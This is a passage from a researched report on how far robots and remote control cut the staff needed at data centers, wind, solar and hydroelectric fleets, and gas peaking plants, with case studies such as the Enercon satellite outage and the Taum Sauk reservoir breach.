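and a technician would have to help about three times per row. At 99% per port the chance would rise to 83%. (The failures cluster at the ends of the switch, so the real numbers would differ somewhat.)

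The test setup was also easier to work on than many real racks. Sarantopoulos and colleagues used a single row of cables with some space between them, while a real switch can hold up to 96 transceivers and a rack can contain hundreds of cables. The robot had trouble with black tabs and cables in dark surroundings, and it could model only upright tabs using its cameras. Sarantopoulos and colleagues think the gripper needs a redesign.

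Microsoft has since worked on denser cabling. According to *CRAFT*, the web page of Microsoft's data center robotics team, one arm now parts the cables with a tool modeled on a chopstick, and a second arm plugs a transceiver into the exposed port. In another demonstration, a robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 AI servers. Plugging in a connector takes fine control of force, because the connector hides the opening and the robot has to feel for it. Microsoft claims a "high success rate" for this but gives no number, so it's unclear whether the new methods beat 83.3%.

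### What university labs can do with cables

Robots outside Microsoft get similar results on related tasks. Chen, Chitamba and colleagues at UC Berkeley report that their robot routed cables successfully 84.5% of the time, averaged over four levels of difficulty. A robot in *Autonomously Unweaving Multiple Cables Using Visual Feedback* (2025) separated tangled electric cables and shoelaces 84% of the time. Neither test took place in a data center, and the tasks differ too much to conclude from the similar numbers that robots share a common limit. But the results suggest that Microsoft's 83.3% was not unusually poor, and that flexible cables are hard for robots in general.

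One reason is that cables of the same color are hard to tell apart in a camera image when they cross each other. *TRACE* (2026) presents software that follows one cable through the clutter, and a robot that can move objects and other cables aside to see what they hide. In 110 real scenes, the software did better than earlier tracing programs and two general AI models, Nano Banana Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. A repair robot needs this skill for the fourth step of the ladder because it must find both ends of the cable it replaces.

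Robots would be easier to compare if they all took the same test. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) proposes a test that uses a board about the size of a small suitcase with densely packed network ports. In one task, the robot moves a cable to the next port. In the other, it unplugs a fiber, brushes the end on a cleaning pad and plugs it back into the same port. An attempt counts only if the cable is fully seated and no other cable on the board is damaged or loose. This is the right rule for a data center, where a repair is no improvement if it breaks a neighboring link. The board is much simpler than a full rack, so a robot that passes might fail in a real data center.

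### Meta's robots in Iowa and Ohio

Meta is testing its robots at working data centers. WIRED interviewed current and former Meta workers about the trials in August 2026, and TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes the interviews.

At Meta's Altoona campus in Iowa, two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics have practiced cabling work since June 2025. At the Prometheus campus in Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components. Techstrong IT describes them as four-wheeled vehicles with a six-jointed arm. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that cuts the power to servers and turns it back on, which clears some faults that remote commands can't fix. A simpler device presses the power button on a Mac Mini when it receives a remote command.

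Meta's older robots do simpler work. Some carry server racks and others track inventory. Both kinds now operate at multiple sites, according to people familiar with the projects. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes the carriers as motorized carts that can carry up to 1,500 kilograms. Meta wanted them partly to protect its staff from injury.

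The repair robots are slower than technicians and need a person to supervise them. Even the inventory robots get stuck at corners and on cables, lose time recharging, and in some cases need workers to move them between buildings. They also have grayscale cameras, so they can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. A color camera would fix that cheaply, but cabling is a much harder problem. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Microsoft's GB200 demonstration involved replacing the connectors on one switch, which is a smaller job than cabling a whole system.

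Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". She may be biased against others' machines because she works in the same field. But Meta has not published a success rate that would prove her wrong, and the Watney robots were still supervised after more than a year.

### Where the 80 percent comes from

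One Meta worker told WIRED that a cable-swapping robot, if it worked, could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. This is the source of the statement, often found in press coverage of the trials, that robots could take over 80% of the work. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* presents this as a worry that robots could replace 80% of data center technicians, which is a much larger claim, and Meta has made no such forecast.

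The 100 MW example campus has 74 workers, 25 of them server and network technicians. Suppose all 25 have the kind of job the worker meant, which is a generous assumption, and robots eliminate the full 80% in the worker's estimate. Five technicians would remain, just enough to fill one post around the clock, and the campus would still need 54 people. The total would fall by only 27%, because guards, electricians and cooling staff don't swap network cables. The robots also wouldn't have helped with the chillers in Sydney.

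TechRepublic suggests Meta may use the robots to expand without hiring technicians at the same rate. This is more plausible than large layoffs, since Meta says it needs more skilled workers and is paying to train them. It would also fit Meta's small planned workforce at Hyperion.

### Robots that only look

Many robots in data centers are used for patrols. Four-legged robots, usually called robot dogs, can walk the grounds by themselves, film around the clock and alert people to intruders, according to Fortune (2026). Merry Frayne, a product director at Boston Dynamics, which makes such robots, said interest from data centers had risen sharply over the past year. She didn't say how many robots had been sold or were in use, and customers' interest is weak evidence of how well the robots work.

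A patrol robot could replace some of the rounds that guards and operators make. On the example campus, 15 of the 74 workers are guards, so even replacing all of them would eliminate fewer jobs than the 20 in the cabling example. A patrol robot that finds a leak can only report it, and someone has to close the valve. With many patrol robots and no repair robots, staff would learn of faults sooner, but it would take just as many people to fix them.

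### How automated each machine is

Most of these machines are at Level 2 on Microsoft Research's scale, which runs from Level 0 (all repairs by hand) to Level 4 (all repairs without supervision). Hong and colleagues rated only their own, and the other ratings in the table are based on their definitions and what is known about the trials.

| Machine | Task | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cleaning unit, used alone | Clean transceivers and fibers | 1 | A technician plugs in the parts |
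| Microsoft's gripper with the cleaning unit | Reseat and clean transceivers | 2 to 3 | Does whole tasks, and a person steps in when it fails |
| Watney robots at Altoona | Swap network cables | 2 | Under supervision |
| ABB robots at Prometheus | Reseat components | 2 | Under supervision |
| Kinova arm | Turn servers off and on | 2 | Under supervision |
| Button-pressing device | Restart small computers | 2 | A person gives the command from a distance |
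| Rack carriers and inventory robots | Move racks, count stock | None | They don't repair anything |
| Robot dogs | Patrol and film | None | They don't repair anything |

A level describes how independently a machine does one particular task. Even if Microsoft's gripper reached Level 3, technicians would still lay new fiber and replace switches by hand, which is Level 0.

### Specialized machines or humanoids

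Hong and colleagues expect many small robots, each built for a few tasks, to do better than a few large ones. They concede the appeal of a single humanoid (a robot shaped like a person) that could walk through the halls and do everything, but in their view data centers barely accommodate the people who work in them. Racks can be 52 units high, about 2.3 meters, and even skilled technicians find it hard to remove heavy equipment at head height or above. Human hands also fit poorly around the ports, where the cables are so dense that technicians sometimes pull a transceiver out by its cable because they can't get a finger to it. A robot with human-like hands would have the same trouble, while a thin gripper can reach in without disturbing neighboring cables.

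Their experience supports this for transceivers, but they studied little else. A data center also has pumps, filters, breakers, doors and stairs, all designed for people. A gripper on a rail could not have climbed to the roof in Sydney to restart a chiller. A humanoid might do each job less well than a specialized machine but still be worth having, because it could do hundreds of rare jobs that nobody would build a specialized machine for. So the choice between them depends on how much of a site's repair work consists of a few common tasks and how much consists of many rare ones. Hong and colleagues began with the common tasks, where their argument is strongest.

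Small modules can also share parts, which makes each one cheaper, and an operator can buy a few at a time. But their reach is limited, and Microsoft's first units worked on a single rack. The 100,000 GPUs in the earlier example would fill 1,250 racks at 80 GPUs each. If the 48 link failures a day were spread evenly, a robot built into each rack would be needed about once every 26 days. A robot that travels along a row or through a whole hall would be busier, but it must move safely among people, and Hong and colleagues were still experimenting with how to do that.

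The newer designs fall between single-purpose modules and humanoid robots. Meta's Watney robots have two arms. Microsoft's cable-parting system uses two UR5e arms, a standard industrial model, and only its chopstick tool is specialized. An arm that can change tools could cover more tasks than a single-purpose module without needing legs or fingers.

### Changing the hardware to suit the robot

Operators could also make the robots' work easier by changing the equipment. Hong and colleagues count tens of different transceiver designs in large data centers. Standards fix the end that plugs into the switch, but the end a technician grips varies in color, shape, material and stiffness. Some fiber connectors have flat ends and others are cut at an eight-degree angle, so the team had to build more flexibility into the cleaning unit than it first planned.

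Much of this variety serves no purpose. A standard pull tab in a bright color would remove one of the problems that Sarantopoulos and colleagues reported, and placing cable ties farther from the switch might reduce crowding at the end ports, where most of their failures occurred. Neither change would require a better robot. But a standard would be hard to introduce because many companies make transceivers, and a buyer gains little until most of the equipment in its halls follows the standard. Companies that replace AI hardware every few years could introduce one faster than those with older halls.

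Microsoft has tried designing for robots from the start in Project Silica, which stores data on pieces of glass. *CRAFT* describes a library built for the project, in which small robots carry the glass between the machines that write, store and read it. The robots handle one kind of object in a space built for them, so they avoid most of the problems that cables cause. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* sets a much broader goal for data centers, with robots that handle hardware from the assembly of the rack to its removal, and lists fiber installation among their tasks.

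Robots that could lay cables might also allow better networks. Researchers have proposed layouts that carry more traffic with the same equipment, but operators don't build them because the wiring is too complicated to install by hand. An operator that built one would rely on its robots more than it would in an ordinary hall, because if they failed, technicians would have to repair that wiring themselves.

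### Who repairs the robots

For now, people look after the robots. At Meta, workers supervise them and move some between buildings. Hong and colleagues hope that shared parts will make their modules easy to maintain, but they don't describe a robot that repairs another robot.

Whether a robot saves any labor depends on how much attention it needs. If a technician takes *m* minutes for a repair and the robot succeeds with a chance of *p*, the human time per repair with the robot is

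*s* + (1 − *p*) × *m* + *u*,

where *s* is the time someone spends supervising it and *u* is the time spent on its own upkeep, averaged over all its repairs. Suppose *m* is 20 minutes and *p* is Microsoft's 83.3%. If one person watches one robot that is slower than a technician, *s* alone is more than 20 minutes and the robot adds work. This is probably the case in Meta's trials, which is normal for a test. If one person watches ten robots that take 30 minutes each, *s* falls to 3 minutes. With 5 minutes of upkeep, the total is 3 + 3.3 + 5 = 11.3 minutes, a saving of a little over 40%. These times are made up, but they show that less supervision can save more labor than a higher success rate. Raising *p* to 100% would save only another 3.3 minutes.

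A site with robots also has to stock parts for them, such as batteries, motors and grippers. If a data center lost its staff, it could use its robots only until one of these parts ran out or a robot broke down in a way the others couldn't fix.

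## Wind, solar and hydroelectric fleets run from a distance

Many owners of wind farms, solar farms and hydroelectric stations have moved control work off site. The American power company NextEra Energy monitors and operates 54 gigawatts of wind, solar and battery plants from one control center in Florida, according to its job advertisement *Sr ROCC Operator* (2026). That capacity is more than ten times the power that the computers at Meta's Hyperion data center will draw, although the plants rarely all produce at full capacity at once.

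### What an operator does about a stopped turbine

Every wind or solar plant in Iberdrola's American fleet has a local control system that records how the machines and the substation are performing and sends the data to the company's operations center. Software there presents the data simply so that operators can spot a stoppage quickly, according to Iberdrola's *Renewable Energy Operation Center (CORE) of USA*. A typical wind farm continuously collects over 200 measurements per turbine, such as wind speed, output and blade angle.

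Many wind turbine stops are automatic shutdowns to prevent damage. Sharpley (2014), in *How wind farm monitoring leads to maximum output*, gives the example of a turbine that shuts down because the wind changes direction faster than the yaw system can turn the rotor to face it. Gusts can also cause a shutdown if the pitch system, which sets the angle of the blades, can't keep up. Nothing is broken in either case, so an operator can usually restart the turbine with a command. At GE's center in Barcelona, a technician corrected a slightly misaligned rotor in northern France with a few mouse clicks, according to GE's *ROC Stars* (2019).

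If the reset fails during the day, the center sends a crew, which usually repairs the turbine the same day. At night it notifies someone on call, and the crew deals with that turbine first in the morning. Technicians check in with the center before they climb. The operator stops the turbine, records who is inside and restarts it only after the technicians report that everyone is out.

The center can also find turbines that are running poorly but haven't stopped. Infigen Energy, the wind company whose methods Sharpley describes, compares each turbine's output at a given wind speed with the site average and with the output of neighboring turbines. If a turbine falls below both, the company examines its pitch and yaw data, so the technicians already have a likely cause when they arrive.

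Sharpley reports that in 2014 many American wind farms still had no certified control center monitoring them around the clock. A 2-megawatt turbine that shuts itself down in strong wind and stays off for ten hours loses up to 20 megawatt-hours, worth $1,000 at $50 per megawatt-hour, plus perhaps $500 in tax credits. Monitoring could cost as little as $1,500 per turbine per year, so one overnight reset could cover a turbine's monitoring cost for the year.

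### Why 85 percent is less than it sounds

In *Digitalization as a shield against COVID-19* (2020), the turbine maker Siemens Gamesa claims that its operators can solve about 85% of failures remotely. GE claims that its operators can solve 80% of issues remotely, each in under ten minutes. Both companies sell remote monitoring, and neither explains what it counts as a failure or an issue.

The definition matters because harmless trips are far more common than broken gearboxes. Suppose a turbine trips ten times a year in gusty weather and breaks down once. The operator clears 10 of the 11 stops (91%) remotely. If each reset takes ten minutes and the repair takes three days, the repair still causes 98% of the lost time.

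Resetting a turbine can also hide a growing fault. Brad Purtell of Invenergy, a large American operator, told a conference that some manufacturers had automated resets fairly well, but his company wanted to know why faults occur. Reuters Events' *Control center owners claim advantage on turbine health* reports that Invenergy uses software to sort reset data from the whole fleet and decide which turbines need a visit.

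### Up to 2,500 turbines per operator

Siemens Gamesa gave enough numbers in 2020 for an estimate of how many turbines one person watches. It had more than 25,000 turbines, four centers and just over 50 employees in them. At five employees per round-the-clock post, 50 people fill ten posts, which comes to

25,000 ÷ 10 = 2,500 turbines per operator on duty.

The center in Pamplona, Spain, had four operators on each shift. If it looked after a quarter of the fleet, each operator on shift was responsible for about 1,600 turbines.

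Infigen's price suggests a smaller number. At $1,500 each, its 1,200 turbines would bring in $1.8 million a year. If all of that went to staff, it would pay for 18 people at $100,000 each. That is enough to staff three or four posts around the clock, so each operator on duty would have 300 to 400 turbines. The salary is a guess, and the calculation leaves no money for software or office space.

| Operator | Fleet | Control centers | Fleet per operator on duty |
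|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Gamesa, 2020 | over 25,000 turbines | 4 | 1,600 to 2,500 turbines (estimate) |
| Infigen, 2014 | over 1,200 turbines | 1 | 300 to 400 turbines (rough estimate) |
| GE, 2019 | over 15,000 turbines, plus solar and storage | 4 | unknown |
| NextEra Energy, 2026 | 54 GW of wind, solar and storage | 1 | unknown |
| Invenergy | about 10 GW, including gas | 1 | unknown |
| Cypress Creek | 3 GW of solar and storage | 1 | unknown |

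One operator could plausibly handle 2,500 turbines if each needed a command once a month. That would mean 30,000 calls a year, or 3.4 an hour, which would take 34 minutes of every hour at GE's ten minutes per call. If the turbines needed help twice as often, the operator would fall behind unless software handled some of the resets. A storm that tripped hundreds of turbines at once would overwhelm the operator in any case, but most of those turbines could safely wait.

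NextEra's operators reset turbines, carry out instructions from grid controllers, write switching orders for high-voltage equipment and manage the first response to an emergency. They work 12-hour rotating shifts at the Florida center, according to NextEra Energy's *Engineering Operator (Renewable Control Center)*. During the pandemic, Siemens Gamesa's operators could work from home over a secure connection, and any center could take over another's turbines, which makes control rooms much easier to replace than crews in the field.

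### The crews behind the control room

Remote resets save field labor mainly by avoiding trips. The times in this example are made up. Each turbine has 12 stops a year that require a reset command, and a visit takes two technicians four hours, including the drive and the climb. Scheduled maintenance takes another 80 hours a year. A technician works 1,796 hours a year, the American average.

| Stops cleared remotely | Visits per turbine per year | Field hours per turbine per year | Turbines per technician | Technicians for 25,000 turbines |
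|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 176 | 10 | about 2,450 |
| 85% | 1.8 | 94 | 19 | about 1,310 |
| All | 0 | 80 | 22 | about 1,110 |

On these assumptions, 50 operators replace more than 1,100 technicians, but over 1,300 technicians are still needed. Better remote control would cut that by only another 200 because most of the remaining work is scheduled maintenance.

Solar farms have a similar division of labor. An inverter, which turns the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current, can trip without being damaged, and NextEra looks for operators who can restore one remotely. A technician has to replace any part inside that has burned out. Rain washes much of the dirt off the panels in wet climates, while crews or brushing robots clean them in deserts.

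Drones now do some of the inspection of blades and panels. A drone can photograph a crack in a blade without anyone climbing, but the repair still requires a person on ropes or a platform, or a robot that a crew brings to the turbine and hoists into place. Such a robot is at Level 1 or 2 on Microsoft Research's scale.

Purtell expects staffing to be a problem for fast-growing companies. They need site technicians and engineers as well as operators, and he thinks building the automation also takes additional people.

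### Why hydroelectric stations came first

Hydroelectric stations ran without attendants decades before anyone built large wind or solar farms. They burn no fuel, so they have no coal to unload, no boiler to tend and no ash to remove. Starting a unit means opening a valve or a set of gates, letting the turbine reach the right speed and connecting the generator once it is synchronized with the grid. Simple relays could do this long before there were computers, and a telephone line could carry the few commands and readings.

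Hydroelectric stations are also often small and far from towns, which makes a resident crew expensive. The Norwegian company Statkraft lists 123 hydroelectric plants totaling 11,452 MW, an average of 93 MW each. Keeping one person at each plant around the clock would take over 600 employees.

The argument is weaker for the largest stations. Six dams on the Yangtze and its upper course have a combined capacity of 71.7 gigawatts but only 110 generating units, according to China Daily (2023). Their owner schedules them together because each dam's outflow feeds the next and the reservoirs have to keep room for floods. But a manager at one of the six, Baihetan, told Huanqiu that operators are on duty there 24 hours a day. Baihetan has 16 one-gigawatt units. If one of them stops for an hour, it loses 1,000 megawatt-hours, 500 times as much as a 2-megawatt wind turbine would, and the crew costs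 little by comparison.

### What still brings people to a hydroelectric plant

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri has an unusually detailed public record because its upper reservoir collapsed in 2005. The plant stores energy by pumping water up to a mountain reservoir at night, then generates up to 450 MW in the daytime by letting the water run back down through the same machines. Operators at another power station, Osage, controlled it by telephone and microwave link. The federal regulator, FERC, investigated the collapse, and its *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) also records much of the plant's ordinary upkeep in the years before.

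Two of the repairs required the company to drain the tunnel between the reservoir and the powerhouse. In autumn 2002, a damaged seal on one unit led to a shutdown of about three weeks. While the tunnel was empty, inspectors found cracks in its steel lining, and welders repaired them. The company planned another three-week shutdown in March 2003 to repair a valve seal. In 2004, contractors spent two months lining the reservoir to stop leaks, which had reached 65 cubic feet per second the year before.

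Smaller jobs came up between these shutdowns. Divers sealed leaks. The lower reservoir filled with sediment, and when its water level dropped too far, the pumps drew debris toward the powerhouse. Large metal grids called trash racks kept the debris out of the pumps, but it still interfered with pumping. Surveyors measured how far the walls had settled, and FERC's engineers and independent consultants inspected the dams. Apart from clearing debris, most of this work was infrequent, but much of it required special skills or a dry tunnel.

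### How 5,800 wind turbines lost their link

Remote operation also depends on a working connection. On 24 February 2022, a cyberattack on a satellite network cut the German turbine maker Enercon off from 5,800 of its turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). The attack disabled about 30,000 satellite terminals across many industries and was not aimed at the wind farms, according to Enercon's statement in EVWind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

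The turbines kept running. Each has its own controller, which can turn the rotor into the wind and stop the machine if something goes wrong. In its first statement, in EVWind, Enercon said the turbines could regulate themselves. But nobody could reset them remotely (Niranjan, 2022, *War highlights energy systems vulnerability*). Enercon also stopped receiving alarms, so it asked the wind farms' owners to report faults. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output if the grid required it.

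The attack had damaged communication hardware in the turbines. To restore the link, Enercon's crews replaced the hardware or set up a mobile-phone connection instead.

| Date | Wind farms reconnected | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | 0 |
| 22 March | 677 | 26 |
| 19 April | 1,217 | 54 |

Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that 618 farms were still cut off on 22 March, so about 1,295 had lost the link in all. By 19 April, more than 95% of the turbines were reconnected. Enercon doesn't say how many site visits this took, but one visit per reconnected farm would be about 1,200, or 22 a day. If two technicians could finish one farm per day, the work would have occupied about 45 people every day for nearly eight weeks.

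The turbines stood on almost 1,300 sites, but they all lost contact at nearly the same time because they shared a satellite service. Similarly, the voltage dip in Sydney had stopped five chillers at once. Enercon acknowledged that many farms had no backup link and began assembling mobile-network kits for them.

It isn't known how much generation was lost because of the outage, and Enercon never published how many turbines tripped and stood idle until someone noticed. The case shows that a turbine can generate for weeks without a control center, but crews were available throughout and could restart any turbine whose owner reported a fault.

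### How false readings emptied a reservoir

At Taum Sauk the remote connection worked, but the water-level readings were wrong. The upper reservoir had no spillway, because only pumps and rain could fill it. Sensors were supposed to stop the pumps before it overflowed.

When contractors lined the reservoir in 2004, they also installed new sensors. Pressure gauges near the bottom measured the weight of the water above them, and software converted this into a water level by assuming that the gauges stayed at a fixed height. They sat in a long plastic pipe that ran down the inner slope, held by cables rather than fastened to the wall. If the pipe bent and lifted the gauges by a distance *d*, there was less water above them, and

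reading = true level − *d*.

With the new sensors, the plant also filled the reservoir a foot higher than before. The old gauge had been attached to a wall that had sunk by about a foot, so when operators believed they were filling to 1,596 feet above sea level, they were actually stopping at 1,595. Now they filled it to 1,596, a foot below the lowest part of the wall.

On 25 September 2005, the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the reservoir wall. Workers on site saw what someone described in an email as "Niagara Falls at the Northwest corner of the reservoir", and the operators switched the plant to generating to lower the water. Two days later, staff found that the water-level readings were 0.4 feet too low and corrected them in software. In early October, they discovered that the readings were wrong because fasteners had broken and the pipe was bowing out to one side.

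The owner, AmerenUE, lowered the pumps' normal shutoff level to 1,594 feet, which left room for an error of up to three feet, and had staff compare the reading with the actual water level once a week. Engineers designed a stronger mounting, and the parts had arrived by 23 November, but the company had trouble scheduling a diver and put off the repair until spring. It didn't tell FERC about the waves or the broken mounting.

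Two backup probes near the top of the wall were supposed to stop the pumps when water touched them. Because they had caused false alarms, staff had raised them to about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet. Both were still several inches below the top of the wall at that spot, but the wall had settled unevenly, and its lowest section was now below both probes. A contractor had also changed the software so that the pumps would stop only after both probes had been wet for a full minute. Another programming error kept one of the two pumps from receiving the probes' signal, but that pump had already stopped by the time the signal would have mattered.

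The final hours went as follows, according to FERC.

| Time | Reading, feet | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:20, 13 December | 1,549.0, then 1,547.5 | The reading drops while both pumps are running, probably because the pipe has moved |
| 04:43, 14 December | 1,591.9 | One pump stops and the other continues |
| about 04:55 | below 1,594 | Water begins to run over the lowest part of the wall |
| about 05:15 | 1,593.4 | The second pump stops and the wall breaks |
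| 05:25 | 1,548.1 | Most of the water is gone |
| 05:38 | about 1,510 | The operator at Osage logs abnormal readings |
| 05:41 | about 1,507 | An emergency dispatcher gets a call about water on a highway |
| 06:00 | 1,504.6 | The plant superintendent confirms that the river below the plant is muddy |

The true level peaked at about 1,597.7 feet, four feet above the reading. Water ran over the wall and washed away the rock beneath it, until a section 656 feet wide gave way. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes, on the same day AmerenUE had scheduled its annual emergency drill. The flood destroyed a state park caretaker's home and injured his family of five, but nobody died, according to Courthouse News.

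The control system had enough data to reveal the problem. The reading had fallen by a foot and a half while two pumps were filling the reservoir, which should have been impossible. The software recorded the drop but had no rule for reporting such changes. Another gauge, in the pipe down to the powerhouse, showed that the readings had shifted on 13 December, although its measurements were unreliable while the pumps were running. Even after the break, when the reading fell by more than 30 feet in five minutes with no generator running, the operator didn't log the problem until 13 minutes later.

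FERC calculated that a single wet probe with a ten-second delay would have stopped the pump slightly earlier and reduced the water going over the wall by about 3.6 inches. If the probes had been in their original positions, at about 1,596 feet, they would probably have prevented the overflow.

A person at the reservoir might have stopped the pumps, as what the workers saw in September suggests. But September's waves came in daylight, and the December overflow began before sunrise. According to Ameren, the owner's consultant estimated that the wall began to fail 10 to 13 minutes after the overflow started. FERC's account gives about 20 minutes. In that time, a guard who walked around the 6,562-foot wall once an hour could easily have missed the overflow.

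The staff of Missouri's utility regulator called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known about the loose sensors for over two months, according to Water Power Magazine. FERC fined the owner $15 million, according to *Taum Sauk P-2277* from the Hydropower Reform Coalition, an advocacy group. Taum Sauk is a weak argument against remote operation itself, because people on site had found the fault and the company kept filling the reservoir for ten weeks without repairing it. It does show that a remote operator can't easily tell a wrong reading from a right one and needs an independent measurement for comparison.

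### How long each kind of plant could run unvisited

Enercon's crews were working throughout the outage, and Taum Sauk's staff checked the reservoir every week. Neither case therefore shows how long such plants could run without any visits, which has to be estimated.

Wind farms can use the same decay model as GPU servers. If a turbine has *λ* stops a year that it can't clear itself, and a control center clears a share *q* of them, half the turbines are standing still after

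ln 2 ÷ (*λ* × (1 − *q*)) years.

| Stops per turbine per year | Half-life with no resets | Half-life with 85% cleared remotely |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 days | 14 months |
| 12 | 21 days | 4.6 months |
| 24 | 11 days | 2.3 months |

The numbers of stops are assumptions, and the 85% is Siemens Gamesa's own claim. If it is right, a fleet lasts almost seven times as long with a control center as without one, regardless of the number of stops. The model leaves out the substation, where one fault can cut off every turbine on a site. NextEra's operators can reset some of those faults remotely, but they can't replace a burned-out transformer. Skipped maintenance would also make failures more common over time.

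A large solar farm has many inverters that fail separately, and its panels have no moving parts unless motors tilt them to follow the sun. If nobody visited the farm, its output would probably decline slowly over months or years as inverters stopped and dirt built up on the panels. This is a guess based on how the equipment works, since none of the operators described here reports how long a farm ran without a visit.

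How long a station would run without staff is harder to estimate for hydroelectric power than for wind or solar, because a hydroelectric station has a few large units rather than many small ones. At Taum Sauk, vibration alarms stopped one unit on 6 October 2005 and the other the next morning, probably because a repair patch had come loose in the tunnel. Without staff, such a plant could have gone from full output to none in a day. Another station with clean water and sound seals might run for months. The sensor mounting at Taum Sauk failed less than 11 months after the reservoir went back into service, so even new equipment doesn't guarantee a year of operation.

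A dam also has to be safe after its turbines stop, because the river keeps flowing. If the dam relies on gates to pass a flood, a person or a machine has to open them. Taum Sauk's lower dam has a 390-foot spillway with no gates, so excess water runs over the top without any sensor or command. When the upper reservoir collapsed, the lower one held most of the flood, and the rest passed safely over the spillway.

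## Gas-fired plants with small crews: the Houston peaking stations

Some gas-fired plants run with very few people because the gas arrives by pipe and nobody on site has to unload fuel. At the stations that the turbine company PROENERGY operates around Houston, four people look after eight gas turbines with a combined capacity of 384 MW. These are peaking stations, which run for a few hours at a time when demand is high. Each turbine is an LM6000, a jet engine that GE adapted to drive a 48 MW generator.

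### Four people for eight turbines

In 2022 PROENERGY ran 30 of these turbines at four sites for its affiliate WattBridge. *WattBridge*, a Combined Cycle Journal article on the fleet's prize-winning staffing plan, lists the crew of an eight-turbine station: a supervisor, a mechanic, an electrical and instrument technician, and an auxiliary operator, who makes rounds and operates equipment by hand. A ten-turbine station has a second electrical technician, so both kinds of station have one person for every 96 MW. Roving crews of two mechanics and two electrical technicians come for large jobs, and operators in Houston and in Sedalia, Missouri, control the turbines remotely.

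The magazine doesn't mention shifts, so its list of four employees could be a headcount or a set of round-the-clock posts. Filling one post around the clock takes five people, so if the list is a headcount, the stations must be empty on many nights. If each job is a round-the-clock post, a station needs 20 people, or about 5 per 100 MW. A headcount seems more likely, since a station hardly needs a supervisor overnight. In PROENERGY's job advertisement *Control Room Operator*, the remote operators' duties also include watching the sites by camera for suspicious activity.

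The people on site are only part of the workforce. If the two smallest stations, with six turbines each at the time, also had four people each, the four sites had 17. Two roving crews would add eight, and two control-room posts (a guess) would add ten. The total would be 35 people, or 2.4 per 100 MW, more than twice the on-site figure. Some of the control-room work is for other plants, though, because PROENERGY has about 4 gigawatts under contract.

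The fleet has since grown to 50 turbines at six sites, or 2,400 MW, according to PROENERGY's *Operations and Maintenance* (2025). San Antonio's public utility, CPS Energy, bought four of the stations for $1.387 billion, according to the American Public Power Association, and a Texas cooperative bought the other two for $768 million in April 2026, according to PROENERGY (2026). PROENERGY still staffs and operates all six. If it has kept its 2022 staffing pattern, 25 people work at the sites.

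These crews are larger relative to the power they deliver than to the plants' capacity, because the turbines are idle most of the time. In 2024 the fleet produced about 2.7 million megawatt-hours, 13% of what it could have produced by running all year. Its output averaged about 307 MW, so 25 people on site is about 8 per 100 MW delivered. Other peakers run even less. NRG Energy expects its new 456 MW plant in Houston to run one or two hours a day on average, according to Houston Public Media's *NRG Energy opens first new power plant in more than 10 years* (2026).

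### Starting a turbine from another city

A gas turbine starts by itself once an operator gives the command. The control system checks the oil pressure, gas supply and valve positions. A starter spins the compressor, and the moving air clears out any leftover gas. Igniters then light the burners, and the engine speeds up until it can run without the starter. When the generator is synchronized with the grid, the control system connects it and adds fuel until the turbine reaches the ordered output. A Houston company that uses an LM6000 told GE that the engine can go from startup to full power in five minutes. PROENERGY's *Remote Operations Centers* (2025) advertises remote starts in under ten minutes.

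Stopping is automatic too. If the control system detects strong vibration, overheating or a gas leak, it cuts off the fuel without waiting for an operator. The operator decides when to start and stop, sets the output and voltage, watches emissions, and works out what caused an alarm. If the screen doesn't show the cause, the operator phones or emails the crew on site.

Some owners keep no staff at their peaking plants. GE Digital's marketing sheet *Remote Operations* (2020) mentions a large American power company that remotely manages "zero-staff" peaking units on a storm-prone coast. Another customer tries to start a distant plant remotely and, if that fails, checks what went wrong before sending an operator.

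Failed starts limit how long such a plant can do without visits. PROENERGY gives its fleet's reliability in 2024 as 99%, over more than 11,000 starts. If this refers to starts, as the 99% for 2022 did, about 110 of them failed, or two a week. Suppose each failure puts a turbine out of service until a technician comes. Without technicians, the share of turbines still working after *n* starts is

0.99ⁿ,

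which falls to one half after 69 starts. At 220 starts a year, that takes less than four months. A second attempt probably clears many of these failures, so the fleet might last considerably longer.

### Oil leaks, cameras and nine pounds of rice

A remote operator can see oil pressure falling but can't tighten a leaking fitting, so technicians on site do that. They also change clogged air and oil filters, top up fluids, and replace batteries and faulty sensors.

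For a borescope inspection, technicians stop the turbine and push a small camera through ports in its casing to look for cracks and burned parts. VBR Turbine Partners' *Independent periodic health inspection* (2025) estimates that a more extensive check of one LM6000 takes about 60 working hours. At that rate, checking all 50 Houston turbines once would take 3,000 hours, or 1.7 people working for a year. Two people can check one turbine in three days, so the work suits a crew that travels between plants.

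Compressors also need cleaning, because dirt on the blades reduces airflow. An operator can start a water wash while the turbine runs, but usually only when the air entering it is above 50°F (10°C). Williams, in *Updating calculations of maintenance intervals, factored hours*, describes a compressor that failed just after somebody started a wash at 27°F. At another site, a turbine lost 3% of its output during a month of freezing weather.

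Luke Williams, a turbine consultant, recommends cleaning the blades with rice in such weather. A worker lowers the turbine to about half load, takes the cap off a pipe near the inlet and slowly pours in the rice, which scours the blades and then burns up. GE's factory in Schenectady used nine pounds of Uncle Ben's, which raised the turbine's output by about 2%. A machine could surely pour the rice, but somebody would have to build and maintain it for a job that few sites need.

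### What boilers and coal add

A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam, which drives another turbine and produces roughly 50% more power from the same gas. The steam system needs pumps, a condenser and treated water, all of which need upkeep. Quail Run Energy Center's *Plant Emergency Plan* requires workers at the plant in Odessa, Texas, to take cooling-tower samples four times a shift if the water chemistry drifts out of range during a shortage.

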